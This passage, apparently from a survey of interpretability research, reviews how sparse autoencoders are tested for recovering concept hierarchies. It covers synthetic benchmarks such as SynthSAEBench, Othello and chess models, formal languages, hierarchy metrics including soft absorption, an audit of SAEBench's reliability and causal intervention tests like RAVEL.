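Bussmann and colleagues placed 20 concepts in a 20-dimensional space and trained a flat SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 features, on the vectors. The flat SAE showed absorption: in the family of concepts they plotted, the parent's feature did not activate when any of its children was present, and the children's directions overlapped with the parent's. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent's feature stayed active, and every learned direction matched a true one with small errors.

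Costa and colleagues adapted this test for their matching pursuit SAE. Their tree has 11 top-level concepts, three of which have three children each. Every vector contains exactly one top-level concept and at most one child, for an average of 1.36 active concepts. They started with all directions at right angles, then made siblings more similar, up to a cosine of 0.9.

Matching pursuit recovered every direction and every activation when siblings were at right angles or had a cosine of 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered the similarities only partly, and at 0.9 it kept parents and children apart but lost the similarity between siblings. Flat SAEs absorbed the parents even in the easiest setting. The Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption in some runs but not others, and it tended to push siblings apart. These results are worse than those Bussmann and colleagues reported for the same design. Costa and colleagues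 trained for 15,000 steps instead of 40,000 and let the strength of each concept vary, and either change could explain the difference.

Shen and colleagues built a graph of 24 concepts instead of a tree. Eight concepts have no parent, eight have one and eight have two. A child can occur only when all its parents do. They also prepared 32 plausible wrong answers, such as a concept that merely tends to occur with the child, a grandparent, or only one of two true parents.

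| Design | Concepts found (of 24) | Correct parent sets (none / one / two parents, 8 each) | Wrong answers rejected (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat SAE | 24 | 8 / 0 / 0 | no links |
| Matryoshka SAE | 19 | 8 / 0 / 0 | no links |
| Tree SAE | 10 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 28 |
| HSAE | 23 | 8 / 2 / 0 | 25 |
| Adaptive Graph SAE | 24 | 8 / 8 / 8 | 32 |

The Adaptive Graph SAE selects parents partly by whether they are all active when the child is, so its perfect score shows that it works when its assumptions hold. The comparison with the other SAEs is harder to interpret. The Tree SAE and the HSAE allow only one parent per feature, so they could not have found any of the sets with two. The flat SAE proposes no links, so it scored 8 only because eight concepts have no parents. It found all 24 concepts, so a search for links after training might have recovered much of the graph, but the table includes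 no such search.

The flat SAE's success also conflicts with the other two tests, in which flat SAEs absorbed the parents. Whether a small test causes absorption evidently depends on details such as how often each concept occurs and how strong it is.

### The design of SynthSAEBench

Twenty concepts without superposition are far simpler than anything in a language model. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) scaled the approach up to 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, or about 21 concepts per dimension. The concept directions are random, with a small adjustment to reduce overlap, but the cosine between a concept and its nearest neighbor still averages about 0.15. They estimate that a billion concepts would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, because overlap depends far more on the number of dimensions than on the number of concepts.

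The hierarchy consists of 128 trees. Each has one concept at the top, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, which makes 85 concepts per tree and 10,880 in total. The other 5,504 concepts belong to no tree. A child can be active only when its parent is, no two siblings can be active together, and a child is stronger when its parent is stronger. There are also weak random correlations between concepts that are not in the same tree.

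Like words in a language, some concepts are much more common than others. The target frequencies range from 0.05 to 40 per cent of samples, and a sample contains 34 active concepts on average.

### One sample, step by step

The benchmark's concepts have no names, but suppose one tree has *animal* at the top, with *bird*, *fish*, *mammal* and *insect* below it. *Owl* is one of four children of *bird*, and *trout* is one of four children of *fish*. *Animal* occurs in 10 per cent of samples, each of its children in 2 per cent, and each grandchild in 0.4 per cent.

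The generator first draws a number for each concept from a normal distribution, and correlated concepts tend to get similar numbers. A concept switches on if its number exceeds a threshold. The threshold for *animal* is 1.28, which its number exceeds 10 per cent of the time.

The threshold for *bird* has to be low enough to offset the later steps, which will often switch *bird* off. Birds should make up a fifth of animals, so the starting probability is 0.2. The three siblings have the same probability, so on average $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ of them compete with *bird*. The generator therefore multiplies 0.2 by $1 + 0.6 = 1.6$, which gives a probability of 0.32 and a threshold of 0.47. This correction is approximate, but here *bird* ends up in 1.97 per cent of samples, close to the target of 2 per cent.

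| Concept | Random number | Threshold | At first | After the tree's rules | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *animal* | 1.5 | 1.28 | on | on | 6.0 |
| *bird* | 0.9 | 0.47 | on | on | 5.4 |
| *fish* | 0.6 | 0.47 | on | off, because *bird* won the draw | 0 |
| *mammal* | −0.2 | 0.47 | off | off | 0 |
| *insect* | 0.1 | 0.47 | off | off | 0 |
| *owl* | 1.1 | 0.47 | on | on | 4.8 |
| *trout* | 0.8 | 0.47 | on | off, because *fish* is off | 0 |

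Each active concept also gets a random strength, with an average between 4 and 5. The generator then multiplies a child's strength by the ratio of its parent's final strength to the parent's average. Suppose *animal* has an average of 5.0 and gets a strength of 6.0, which is 1.2 times its average. If the strength drawn for *bird* is 4.5, the generator multiplies it by 1.2 to get 5.4. The average for *bird* is 4.5, so its ratio is also 1.2, and a strength of 4.0 drawn for *owl* becomes 4.8.

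The activation vector is the sum of everything that remains:

$$a = 6.0\,d_{\text{animal}} + 5.4\,d_{\text{bird}} + 4.8\,d_{\text{owl}} + \dots + b,$$

where each $d$ is a concept's direction, the dots stand for the active concepts outside this tree, and $b$ is a small fixed offset. The direction $d_{\text{bird}}$ contains only what birds add to *animal*. The benchmark thus builds in an approximate form of the parent-plus-refinement arrangement that Park and colleagues derived. An SAE trained on these vectors should learn one feature for each refinement.

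### How the benchmark scores an SAE

One score compares directions. It pairs each SAE feature with a different concept, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and then takes the average:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i| .$$

Here $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $d_i$ is the direction of the concept paired with it, and $m$ is the number of pairs. MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient, and a score of 1 means that every paired direction is correct.

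The other score, F1, compares activations. It treats each feature as a detector for the concept whose direction is most similar. Precision $P$ is the share of the feature's active samples that contain the concept, and recall $R$ is the share of the concept's samples on which the feature is active. The score combines them as

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and averages the result over all features.

The earlier example of absorption shows why both are useful. Animals make up 30 per cent of inputs and dogs 10 per cent, and the *dog* feature has absorbed *animal*. The *animal* feature has the right direction but misses every dog, so it has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8. The *dog* feature is active on exactly the right inputs, but its direction is halfway between *animal* and the refinement for dogs, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. The MCC for the pair is $(1 + 0.71)/2 \approx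 0.85$.

Neither score uses the true parent-child links. The 128 trees contain 10,752 of these links, but an SAE that found every concept could get a perfect score even if it assigned every child to the wrong parent. SynthSAEBench therefore tests whether SAEs can recover the concepts in a hierarchy, which must happen before the concepts can be linked.

### Results on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 features each, a quarter of the number of concepts. They chose this size because language models probably contain more concepts than any SAE has features. They trained each SAE on 200 million samples and varied the average number of active features from 15 to 45, with five runs per setting.

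Matryoshka SAEs scored best at recovering both directions and activations, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but they reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but did badly on both measures of recovery. BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations in each batch, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature, are widely used flat designs. They performed almost identically and ranked between the other two.

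Allowing more active features raised recall but lowered precision, so getting the *bird* feature to catch every bird means accepting more false alarms. No setting eliminated both misses and false alarms.

Linear probes trained on the same vectors reached an average F1 of 0.974, so a linear classifier could recover most of what the SAEs missed. The comparison favours the probes, which learned from labelled samples, each used the best of 499 thresholds, and covered the 4,096 most common concepts. An SAE feature counted as active whenever its strength was above zero. Better SAE thresholds might close part of the gap, but they could not correct a feature whose direction mixes two concepts.

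The ranking hardly changed when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso altered the data. With deeper trees, which had two children per parent and six levels below the top, Matryoshka SAEs still recovered concepts best and matching pursuit still reconstructed best. Stronger correlations between concepts improved most reconstructions but slightly lowered F1, as SAEs merged concepts that often occur together. When concepts varied greatly in strength, the simplest SAE, with the standard sparsity penalty, had the most accurate directions, which they cannot explain.

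### Why matching pursuit succeeds on one test and fails on another

Matching pursuit recovered a small tree perfectly in Costa and colleagues' own test but recovered concepts poorly on SynthSAEBench. The most important difference between the tests is superposition. Costa and colleagues used 20 directions in 20 dimensions, so the space had room for every concept, and they kept concepts at different levels of the tree at right angles to each other. If a vector contains only *animal*, the algorithm selects *animal* and subtracts it, leaving nothing for another feature to reconstruct.

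On SynthSAEBench, there is almost always a remainder, and some unrelated feature will point partly towards it. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a random remainder typically has a cosine of about 0.14 with it. Selecting that feature removes about 2 per cent of the remaining squared error, even if its concept is absent. In 256 dimensions, where directions overlap more, selecting the closest feature removes about 5 per cent.

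Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of overlap between directions by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but scored lower on recovering concepts, while all the other designs explained less of the variance. This is good evidence that matching pursuit improves its reconstructions by fitting accidental overlaps.

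The two tests also used different stopping rules. Costa and colleagues let the algorithm stop once the remainder was close to zero or the set of selected features no longer changed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran it for a fixed number of steps because, they said, early stopping complicates training and had not improved results elsewhere. Extra steps give the algorithm more chances to fit overlaps, so this difference may explain part of the failure. But with four times as many concepts as features, the remainder would seldom get close to zero, so the first of Costa and colleagues' two conditions would rarely have been met.

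### What success and failure mean on generated data

All of these generated datasets assume that every concept is a direction and that directions combine by addition, which is the situation SAEs were designed for. A method that succeeds on them may still fail on a real network, where some concepts, such as the days of the week, take up more than one dimension. A failure is more informative, because if an SAE cannot recover concepts that are directions, there is little reason to trust it where they may not be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore describe their benchmark as a lower bound that any good design should pass, and they report that it reproduces several known weaknesses of SAEs trained on language models. Because the correct answers are known, the benchmark can also help check the metrics that researchers apply to language models.

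A failure counts against a method only if the other settings are reasonable. Nobody knows how many concepts a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess. Making the SAEs four times too small also makes them more likely to mix concepts, with or without a hierarchy. The low scores therefore combine the effects of hierarchy, superposition, correlation and limited SAE size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard recovery under these conditions as the goal, since all of them probably apply at once to SAEs for language models.

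### Board games

A benchmark that uses a trained network doesn't have to assume that concepts are directions, because the network develops its own representation. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models, one trained on 20 million random games of Othello and the other on 16 million human chess games. The training data contained only lists of moves, not board positions, yet the chess model produces a legal move 99.8 per cent of the time.

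The moves in a game determine the position, so the researchers know which concepts apply at every point. For chess, they listed 768 facts of the form "there is a white knight on f3", one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. They listed 128 for Othello. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations from the sixth of the models' eight layers.

They used two scores. Coverage (unrelated to activation coverage) finds the single feature that best detects each fact and averages the F1 scores. Board reconstruction uses all features that are at least 95 per cent precise for some fact. If any of them is active, the fact counts as true, and the score measures how well the resulting board matches the real one. The table shows the best results:

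| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With a real network, a missing feature can mean that the SAE failed or that the network never represented the concept. The probes help distinguish these cases because they detect nearly every fact, so the information is in the activations and the low coverage must come from the SAEs. The results from the untrained model show that most of the SAEs' success depends on what the network learned. However, the untrained model's coverage is still 0.27 for Othello, so a moderate score can arise without any learning, perhaps because the latest move alone reveals something about the board.

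The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that SAEs often divide a fact among several features. Suppose three features each detect a different third of the positions with a knight on f3, without any false alarms. The best single feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. Together, the three features detect every such position, which gives an F1 of 1. The dictionary then contains features for the children of "knight on f3" but none for the parent.

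Some features were more general, such as one that responded whenever a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. Board games also provide true is-a relations, since every position with a knight on f3 is a position with a piece on f3. Neither score tests whether an SAE recovers these relations.

Doubling the dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 features improved both new scores but made no difference to the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues caution that they chose the facts themselves, so a feature for a real concept outside their list doesn't count toward the scores. Researchers still use Othello models, for example in *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which is about detecting rule violations.

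### Formal languages

Researchers also know the correct structure of an artificial language, because they write its grammar. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on three such languages: correctly matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions, and simple English sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. More than 99 per cent of the strings the models generated followed the rules.

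Some SAE features corresponded to parts of these grammars. In the bracket language, one feature was active when the number of open brackets passed a threshold. In the arithmetic language, another was active when exactly one more expression was needed to complete the string. The English model had a feature for each part of speech. Such features appeared reliably in SAEs that keep the $k$ strongest activations, but were consistently absent from SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty.

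Even with the better design, the results depended heavily on how the researchers scaled the SAE's inputs and outputs. They replaced the English model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and counted how many of the model's sentences were still grammatical. With no scaling, 92 per cent were, but when they normalised both the inputs and the reconstructions, the share fell to 0.4 per cent. The network and its concepts were the same in both cases, so a poor result from one SAE is weak evidence that a network lacks a concept.

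Menon and colleagues then tested whether the features affect what the model does. They fixed the arithmetic feature at a high value, at zero and at a low value while the model completed unfinished strings. In their four examples, the strings were missing 4, 1, 2 and 8 expressions, and the model added exactly that number every time. Changing the adjective feature also had almost no effect on the English model's sentences. Both features closely matched a concept in the grammar, but neither influenced the output as expected.

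To encourage features that do have an effect, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = \big\lVert\, g(\lambda\, l_1 + (1-\lambda)\, l_2) - \big(\lambda\, g(l_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(l_2)\big) \big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $l_1$ and $l_2$ are the feature activations for two similar tokens in the same string, $g$ is the rest of the computation from the features to the output, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the features are halfway between those of the two tokens, the output should also be halfway between their outputs.

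With this term, strengthening the adjective feature changed the mix of words as predicted. Only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar, so the feature should make nouns more likely. But the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply as soon as the mix of words changed noticeably.

The method produced such features only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. Position in the sentence does not affect what can follow these words, but what can follow a noun depends on whether it is the subject or the object. Menon and colleagues suggest that the new term favours simple, nearly linear effects, which would also explain why the method produced none in the bracket and arithmetic languages, where the model has to keep count.

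A sentence's grammar tree is a hierarchy of parts, since a noun phrase contains a noun but is not a more general kind of noun. The is-a relations in these languages link individual words to their parts of speech. The feature for adjectives could be a parent in an is-a hierarchy, but the tests do not check whether features for particular adjectives fall under it.

*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) used the same English grammar to compare more SAE designs. Each word in this grammar belongs to one part of speech, so features for different parts of speech should never be active together, but some were in every design except SpaDE. The parts of speech also took up different numbers of dimensions in the activations, so an SAE with a fixed number of active features could not suit all of them equally well.

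### Networks with a known algorithm

In board games and formal languages, researchers know the rules but not how the network represents them. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers that carry out known algorithms. Its creators compiled short programs directly into networks, then trained more natural networks to compute the same steps in the same places. This lets researchers check extracted concepts against what happens inside the network as well as what is true of its inputs.

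The benchmark tests methods that look for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. One such method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter. It found the true circuits much more accurately than subnetwork probing, an older method, but its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a version of edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of each connection instead of removing it.

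The argument for *InterpBench*, similar to the one for SynthSAEBench, is that a method that misses the circuit in such a simple network is unlikely to find the right one in a large language model. But each network carries out only one algorithm, while a language model handles many tasks at once. The collection also has no concept hierarchy to recover. A comparable test for ontologies would need networks whose internal steps depend on a known hierarchy, such as a network that must compute *bird* before it can compute *owl*.

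## Judging a hierarchy when the true one is unknown

Researchers know the true hierarchy in data they generate, but not in a large model. They can still check whether an extracted hierarchy has the properties that any good one should have. Until recently, each group chose its own properties and relied mostly on well-chosen examples. In June 2026, Grandien and colleagues drew up a common list of properties from older work on taxonomies and studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and turned it into scores that need no labelled data.

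### Seven requirements

| Requirement | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Readable nodes | how similar the inputs that activate a feature are to one another |
| Specific children | the share of links in which the child's inputs are more alike than the parent's |
| Similar siblings | how similar the typical inputs of a parent's children are |
| Implication | how often the parent is active when the child is |
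| Dominance | how often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both are active |
| Frequent refinement | how often at least one child is active when the parent is |
| Correlated strengths | whether the parent and its strongest child grow stronger together |

The score for readable nodes is an average similarity over pairs of images, in which images that activate the feature strongly count for more:

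$$s_m(f) = \frac{\sum_{x,x'} \tilde a_f(x)\,\tilde a_f(x')\,\cos\big(e(x), e(x')\big)}{\sum_{x,x'} \tilde a_f(x)\,\tilde a_f(x')} .$$

Here $\tilde a_f(x)$ is the feature's strength on image $x$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $e(x)$ is the image's vector from an encoder such as CLIP. Photographs of owls resemble each other more than photographs of birds in general, so an *owl* feature should score higher than a *bird* feature. Grandien and colleagues therefore also use this score to measure how specific a feature is. To test this, they treated each class in the ImageNet hierarchy as a feature active on exactly the images in that class. The child scored higher than its parent in 94 per cent of parent-child links.

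The last four requirements concern activations. Implication is the activation coverage that many methods use to find parents in the first place. Dominance and correlation also take the strength of the activations into account:

$$\text{dominance}(p,c) = P\big(a_p \ge a_c \mid a_p > 0,\ a_c > 0\big), \qquad \text{correlation}(p) = \rho\Big(a_p,\ \max_{c \in C(p)} a_c\Big).$$

$C(p)$ is the set of the parent's children, and $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the values rather than their size. The correlation covers only inputs where at least one child is active.

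These conditions should hold on average rather than for every image. A photograph of a gull may activate *bird* and none of its children because the dictionary has no gull feature. A photograph may clearly show a racket without showing whether it is for tennis or squash, so *tennis racket* can reasonably activate more strongly than *tennis*.

### Soft absorption

Suppose that *bird* has two children and that the SAE gives these strengths on five photographs:

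| Photograph | *bird* | *owl* | *canary* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

*Bird* and *owl* are both active on the first three photographs, and *bird* is at least as strong as *owl* on two of them, so the dominance of the link between them is 2/3. The dominance of the link between *bird* and *canary* is 0, because *bird* is weaker than *canary* on the only photograph where both are active. The average over the two links is 1/3.

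The correlation uses only the first four photographs. The strengths of *bird* are 9, 7, 5 and 3, and those of its strongest child are 2, 4, 6 and 8. The orders are opposite, so the correlation is −1. Yet *bird* is active on every photograph that activates *owl* or *canary*, so implication is perfect, and a graph built from activation coverage would include both links.

Grandien and colleagues call this pattern soft absorption. The parent stays active but weakens as the child grows stronger, whereas in hard absorption the parent is inactive when the child is active. The dog example from earlier shows how this can happen. Let the vector for a dog be $a + s\,r$, where $a$ is the *animal* direction, $r$ is what distinguishes dogs, and $s$ is how strongly the photograph shows it. If the *dog* feature has taken over part of the animal direction, it might contribute $s\,(0.6a + r)$. The *animal*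 feature then supplies the rest, $(1 - 0.6s)\,a$. Its strength is 0.7 when $s$ is 0.5, 0.4 when $s$ is 1, and 0.1 when $s$ is 1.5. The reconstruction is exact in all three cases, so the reconstruction error does not penalize soft absorption.

### Six autoencoders compared

Grandien and colleagues trained six types of SAE, each with about 6,100 features, on image vectors from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B, a Google language model that also accepts images. Five appeared in earlier sections. The sixth, EWG-SAE, sorts its features into fixed groups and gives each group a different sparsity penalty. The H-SAE has built-in links, but for the other five types the researchers built a graph from activation coverage with a threshold of 0.9. The table shows the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

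| Design | Features in the graph | Features with children | Levels in the longest chain | Features at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat SAE | 2,120 | 225 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity limits | 3,341 | 1,372 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | – | – |

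Most of the hierarchies therefore have two levels. The matching-pursuit SAE produced no graph, probably because each step explains only what the previous features left unexplained, so similar features are rarely active together. Linking its features by masked cosine similarity instead did produce a graph, but the child was more specific than its parent in only 3 per cent of the links.

The flat SAE did well at making children specific and siblings similar, but its parents often activated more weakly than their children and seldom at the same time as any of them. EWG-SAE was no better. The Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries had more consistent activations, but it mostly learned broad features, and its children were more specific than their parents only about as often as expected by chance.

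Only the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity limits had a deep graph. Its parent features were active together with their children more often than those in the flat SAE, although this was still rare for its top-level features. The improvement is surprising because a very tight limit on the number of active features should encourage absorption. But the limits in this version ranged from 64 active features to all 6,144, which may have been too loose to encourage it much.

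Its extra depth is also less impressive than it looks. About 1,700 of its features, mostly at the lower levels, had a sibling that was active on so many of the same images that the two may be duplicates. Duplicates raise the score for similar siblings. Second-level features were clearly more specific than their first-level parents, but further down, children and parents differed little in specificity, so many of those links may connect features that are about equally general.

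The H-SAE had the opposite problem. Its built-in links give it perfect implication, but its score for specific children was close to zero (chance is 0.5), because in nearly every link the child's images were less alike than the parent's. One parent responded to landscapes and pollution, but the images that most activated one of its children had nothing recognisable in common. A low score can mean that a child is either more general than its parent or meaningless, since both kinds of child respond to dissimilar images. Grandien and colleagues inspected examples and concluded that the children were mostly meaningless.

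This H-SAE had only 361 general features, and 32 were active on each image, so the average general feature was active on about 9 per cent of images. Muchane and colleagues, who designed the H-SAE, trained versions with thousands of general features on text, and those may have better sub-features.

Soft absorption affected every design for which Grandien and colleagues had a graph. The average correlation between parents and children was positive, but each SAE had many parents that weakened as their children grew stronger. The designs ranked similarly for all three encoders, so they attribute these problems mainly to how SAEs are trained. They suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations may be more useful than a sparser one without meaningful structure.

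Which scores matter depends on the purpose. Exploring what a model has learned requires readable features and sensible links. Steering a model by adjusting a whole branch also requires parent and child features to be active together.

### Groupings that the scores cannot judge

One top-level feature in the CLIP hierarchy has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Swimming pools and billiard tables look very different, but CLIP learned from photographs paired with captions, and English uses the word "pool" for both. In another branch, *angel* appears among the birds, presumably because of the wings.

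Other groups make no sense even in this way. An automatic naming method gave the label *asheville* to a feature for birds in flight, and that feature's children included images of the moon and plants. Several children of a feature called *moroccan* responded to placeholder graphics instead of photographs.

Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot fully measure whether a hierarchy makes sense to people. The scores estimate similarity of meaning from the encoder's own vectors, so a grouping caused by a quirk of CLIP can look coherent. The results also depend on how the researchers built the graph, and activation coverage tests only one of their seven requirements. A different method might find a better hierarchy in the same SAE.

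### WordNet as a standard

Comparing an extracted hierarchy with WordNet avoids this dependence on the encoder, but a mismatch can have several causes. The SAE may have merged two concepts that the network represents separately, or the graph method may have linked features that merely occur together. The network may also group concepts differently from WordNet. Wittenmayer and colleagues extract relations from the data because, they argue, a taxonomy imposed by people may not match a model's representations.

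Measured against WordNet, the link between *pool* and billiards would be an error. If the grouping accurately describes CLIP, though, correcting it would make the hierarchy more sensible but less faithful to the model. One test would be to compare CLIP's average vectors for each category of photograph, without the SAE. If billiard tables lie closer to swimming pools than to other indoor games, the grouping is already present in CLIP. If captions are responsible, the grouping should be absent from DINOv2, which was trained without text.

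Agreement with WordNet is easier to interpret than disagreement. A faulty method is unlikely to reproduce much of a human hierarchy by accident if it finds far less of that hierarchy in an untrained network. But we can't tell from a low score alone whether the method or WordNet is at fault.

### What people think of the links

Wittenmayer and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate the links in their graph. The workers saw 990 parent-child pairs and 110 random pairs, with each feature represented by three photographs in which the activating regions were highlighted. They rated how closely the two concepts in each pair were related on a five-point scale, and judged most of the parent-child pairs to be mostly or fully related.

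The researchers excluded anyone who gave a random pair more than three points. This removes careless answers, but it also means no random pair can score above three in the final results, so the random pairs are no longer a fair comparison.

Being related is also a much lower standard than being parent and child. *Owl* is closely related to *canary* and to *nest*, but it isn't the parent of either. The high ratings are therefore compatible with the earlier check, in which GPT-5.5 found a clear parent and child in only about half of the pairs whose concepts it could recognise.

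In a separate task, participants rated whether the images for a single feature had something in common. They rated more than half of the features as mostly or completely consistent. Frequently active features scored slightly lower, probably because general concepts cover more varied images. Parents in a hierarchy are therefore harder for people to check than their children.

### An audit of the standard tests

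Papers on new SAE designs often support their claims with small improvements on SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs in language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examined SAEBench's measures of general quality. David Chanin had earlier led the research on absorption in first-letter features and helped create SynthSAEBench.

Several of these tests are relevant to hierarchies. Sparse probing measures how well a few features can detect a labelled concept. Automatic interpretation has a language model describe a feature and measures how well the description predicts when the feature is active. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether an SAE separates concepts at the same level, such as four professions. It trains a probe for each profession, switches off the features that most influence one probe, and measures how much more that probe's accuracy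 falls than the others'. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe for profession on data in which profession always coincides with gender, then checks whether switching off the gender features reduces the probe's reliance on gender.

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. Any difference between the results is then noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, the scores of two SAEs have to differ by about

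$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before a single run of each gives good evidence that one is better.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation as a share of the score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 tasks, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
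| TPP, 10 features | 0.025 | 39% | 0.039 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself.

The next check measured SAEs' scores over the course of training. Scores should rise as an SAE learns, but with 500 features switched off, both TPP and SCR fell. SCR with 10 features switched off, its standard setting, also fell for two of the four SAEs.

Chanin then compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of nested levels, training each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures differed reliably between the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different version scored best in each of the three runs. Researchers who compare similar hierarchical designs after a single training run may therefore choose one that scored best by chance.

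The last check used SynthSAEBench, where the true concepts are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on its data and compared their test scores with how accurately they recovered the concepts' directions. On most tasks, sparse probing ranked the SAEs in roughly the order of their accuracy, with correlations up to 0.87. TPP at its standard setting had a correlation of −0.03. SCR reached 0.65 with 10 features but fell to −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 features, SCR ranked 11 trained SAEs above a perfect one that Chanin built from the true concepts. Chanin recommends abandoning TPP and SCR.

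The tests that passed also don't check whether a feature's decoder direction is right. Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so each feature kept its activations but received another feature's direction. The scores for sparse probing and automatic interpretation hardly changed, because these tests use only the activations. A hierarchy could do well on both even if the directions of its parents and children were completely wrong.

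Chanin did not audit SAEBench's absorption test, because it detects one failure rather than measuring general quality. Yet much of the case for hierarchical SAEs depends on that test. The fall in the absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05 with Matryoshka training is probably too large to be noise. It is much less certain that the Adaptive Graph SAE's 9.2 per cent is really better than the HSAE's 10.2. SynthSAEBench would also be a good place to test the absorption measure, because its true parents and children are known.

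### Does the network use the hierarchy?

A hierarchy can pass all of these tests and still describe only the network's inputs. Every owl is a bird, so an *owl* feature and a *bird* feature will be active together even if nothing later in the network depends on the *bird* feature. To find out whether anything does, researchers have to change the *bird* feature and see what happens to the output.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, developed such a test from facts about cities, physical objects, verbs, occupations and Nobel laureates. It replaces part of a model's activations with the values they would have on another input:

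1. Give the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", which it should complete with "Europe".
2. Give it "Tokyo is a large city" and record the value of the feature that supposedly represents the continent.
3. Run the first prompt again with the feature set to the value from Tokyo. The answer should change to "Asia".
4. Make the same replacement in the prompt "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

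The cause score is the share of answers that change as intended, and the isolation score is the share of other answers that stay the same. The final score is their average. For example, if 70 per cent of the answers about continents change as intended and 90 per cent of the other answers stay the same, the final score is 0.8. An advantage of using recorded values rather than invented ones is that real inputs produce them.

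Huang and colleagues' own method was the most successful in the language model Llama2-7B. It learns from labelled examples which part of the activations to replace, and trains on both goals at once. SAEBench includes a version of the test for SAEs, and Chanin found its combined score highly repeatable. The score also fell from 0.70 to 0.29 for the shuffled decoder, which sparse probing failed to detect.

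But isolation is the wrong goal for a hierarchy. Huang and colleagues note that a city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. If an intervention makes a model place Paris in Japan, a model with consistent knowledge should also place it in Asia. The test would count that second change as a failure. A test for hierarchies would have to require effects in one direction and penalize them in the other.

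For example, suppose a model reads about an owl and then answers two questions, one about what covers the animal's body and one about what it eats. If the model uses the hierarchy, its answers should change as follows:

| Replacement | Body covering | Food |
|---|---|---|
| none | feathers | mice |
| *owl* by *canary* | feathers | seeds |
| *bird* and *owl* by *fish* and *trout* | scales | insects |

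Changing the child, *owl*, should affect only what distinguishes owls from canaries, while changing the whole *bird* branch should also affect what birds have in common. Switching off *owl* should leave a bird of no particular kind, but if *owl* has absorbed *bird*, switching it off will remove both.

The most informative experiment would replace *bird* with *fish* and leave *owl* in place. If the model then answers "scales", it was relying on the parent feature for the body covering. If it still answers "feathers", the link between the two features plays no part in the answer, and the model may have stored that fact directly with owls. The spelling interventions on the Adaptive Graph SAE did not test this.

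*AxBench* (2025) tested whether steering, which changes a model's activations, can bring a chosen concept into the model's response to an ordinary instruction. It found that SAEs did worse than even simple methods, such as asking for the concept in the prompt or adding the difference between the average activation vectors with and without the concept.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this result understates what SAEs can do. When they used a supervised procedure to select and label features, their SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA, a standard way of fine-tuning a model through a small number of extra weights. This suggests that many dictionaries contain useful features that are hard to find or wrongly labelled. They also found that successful steering may not require very sparse SAEs, which fits Grandien and colleagues' suggestion to relax sparsity to get more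 consistent activations.

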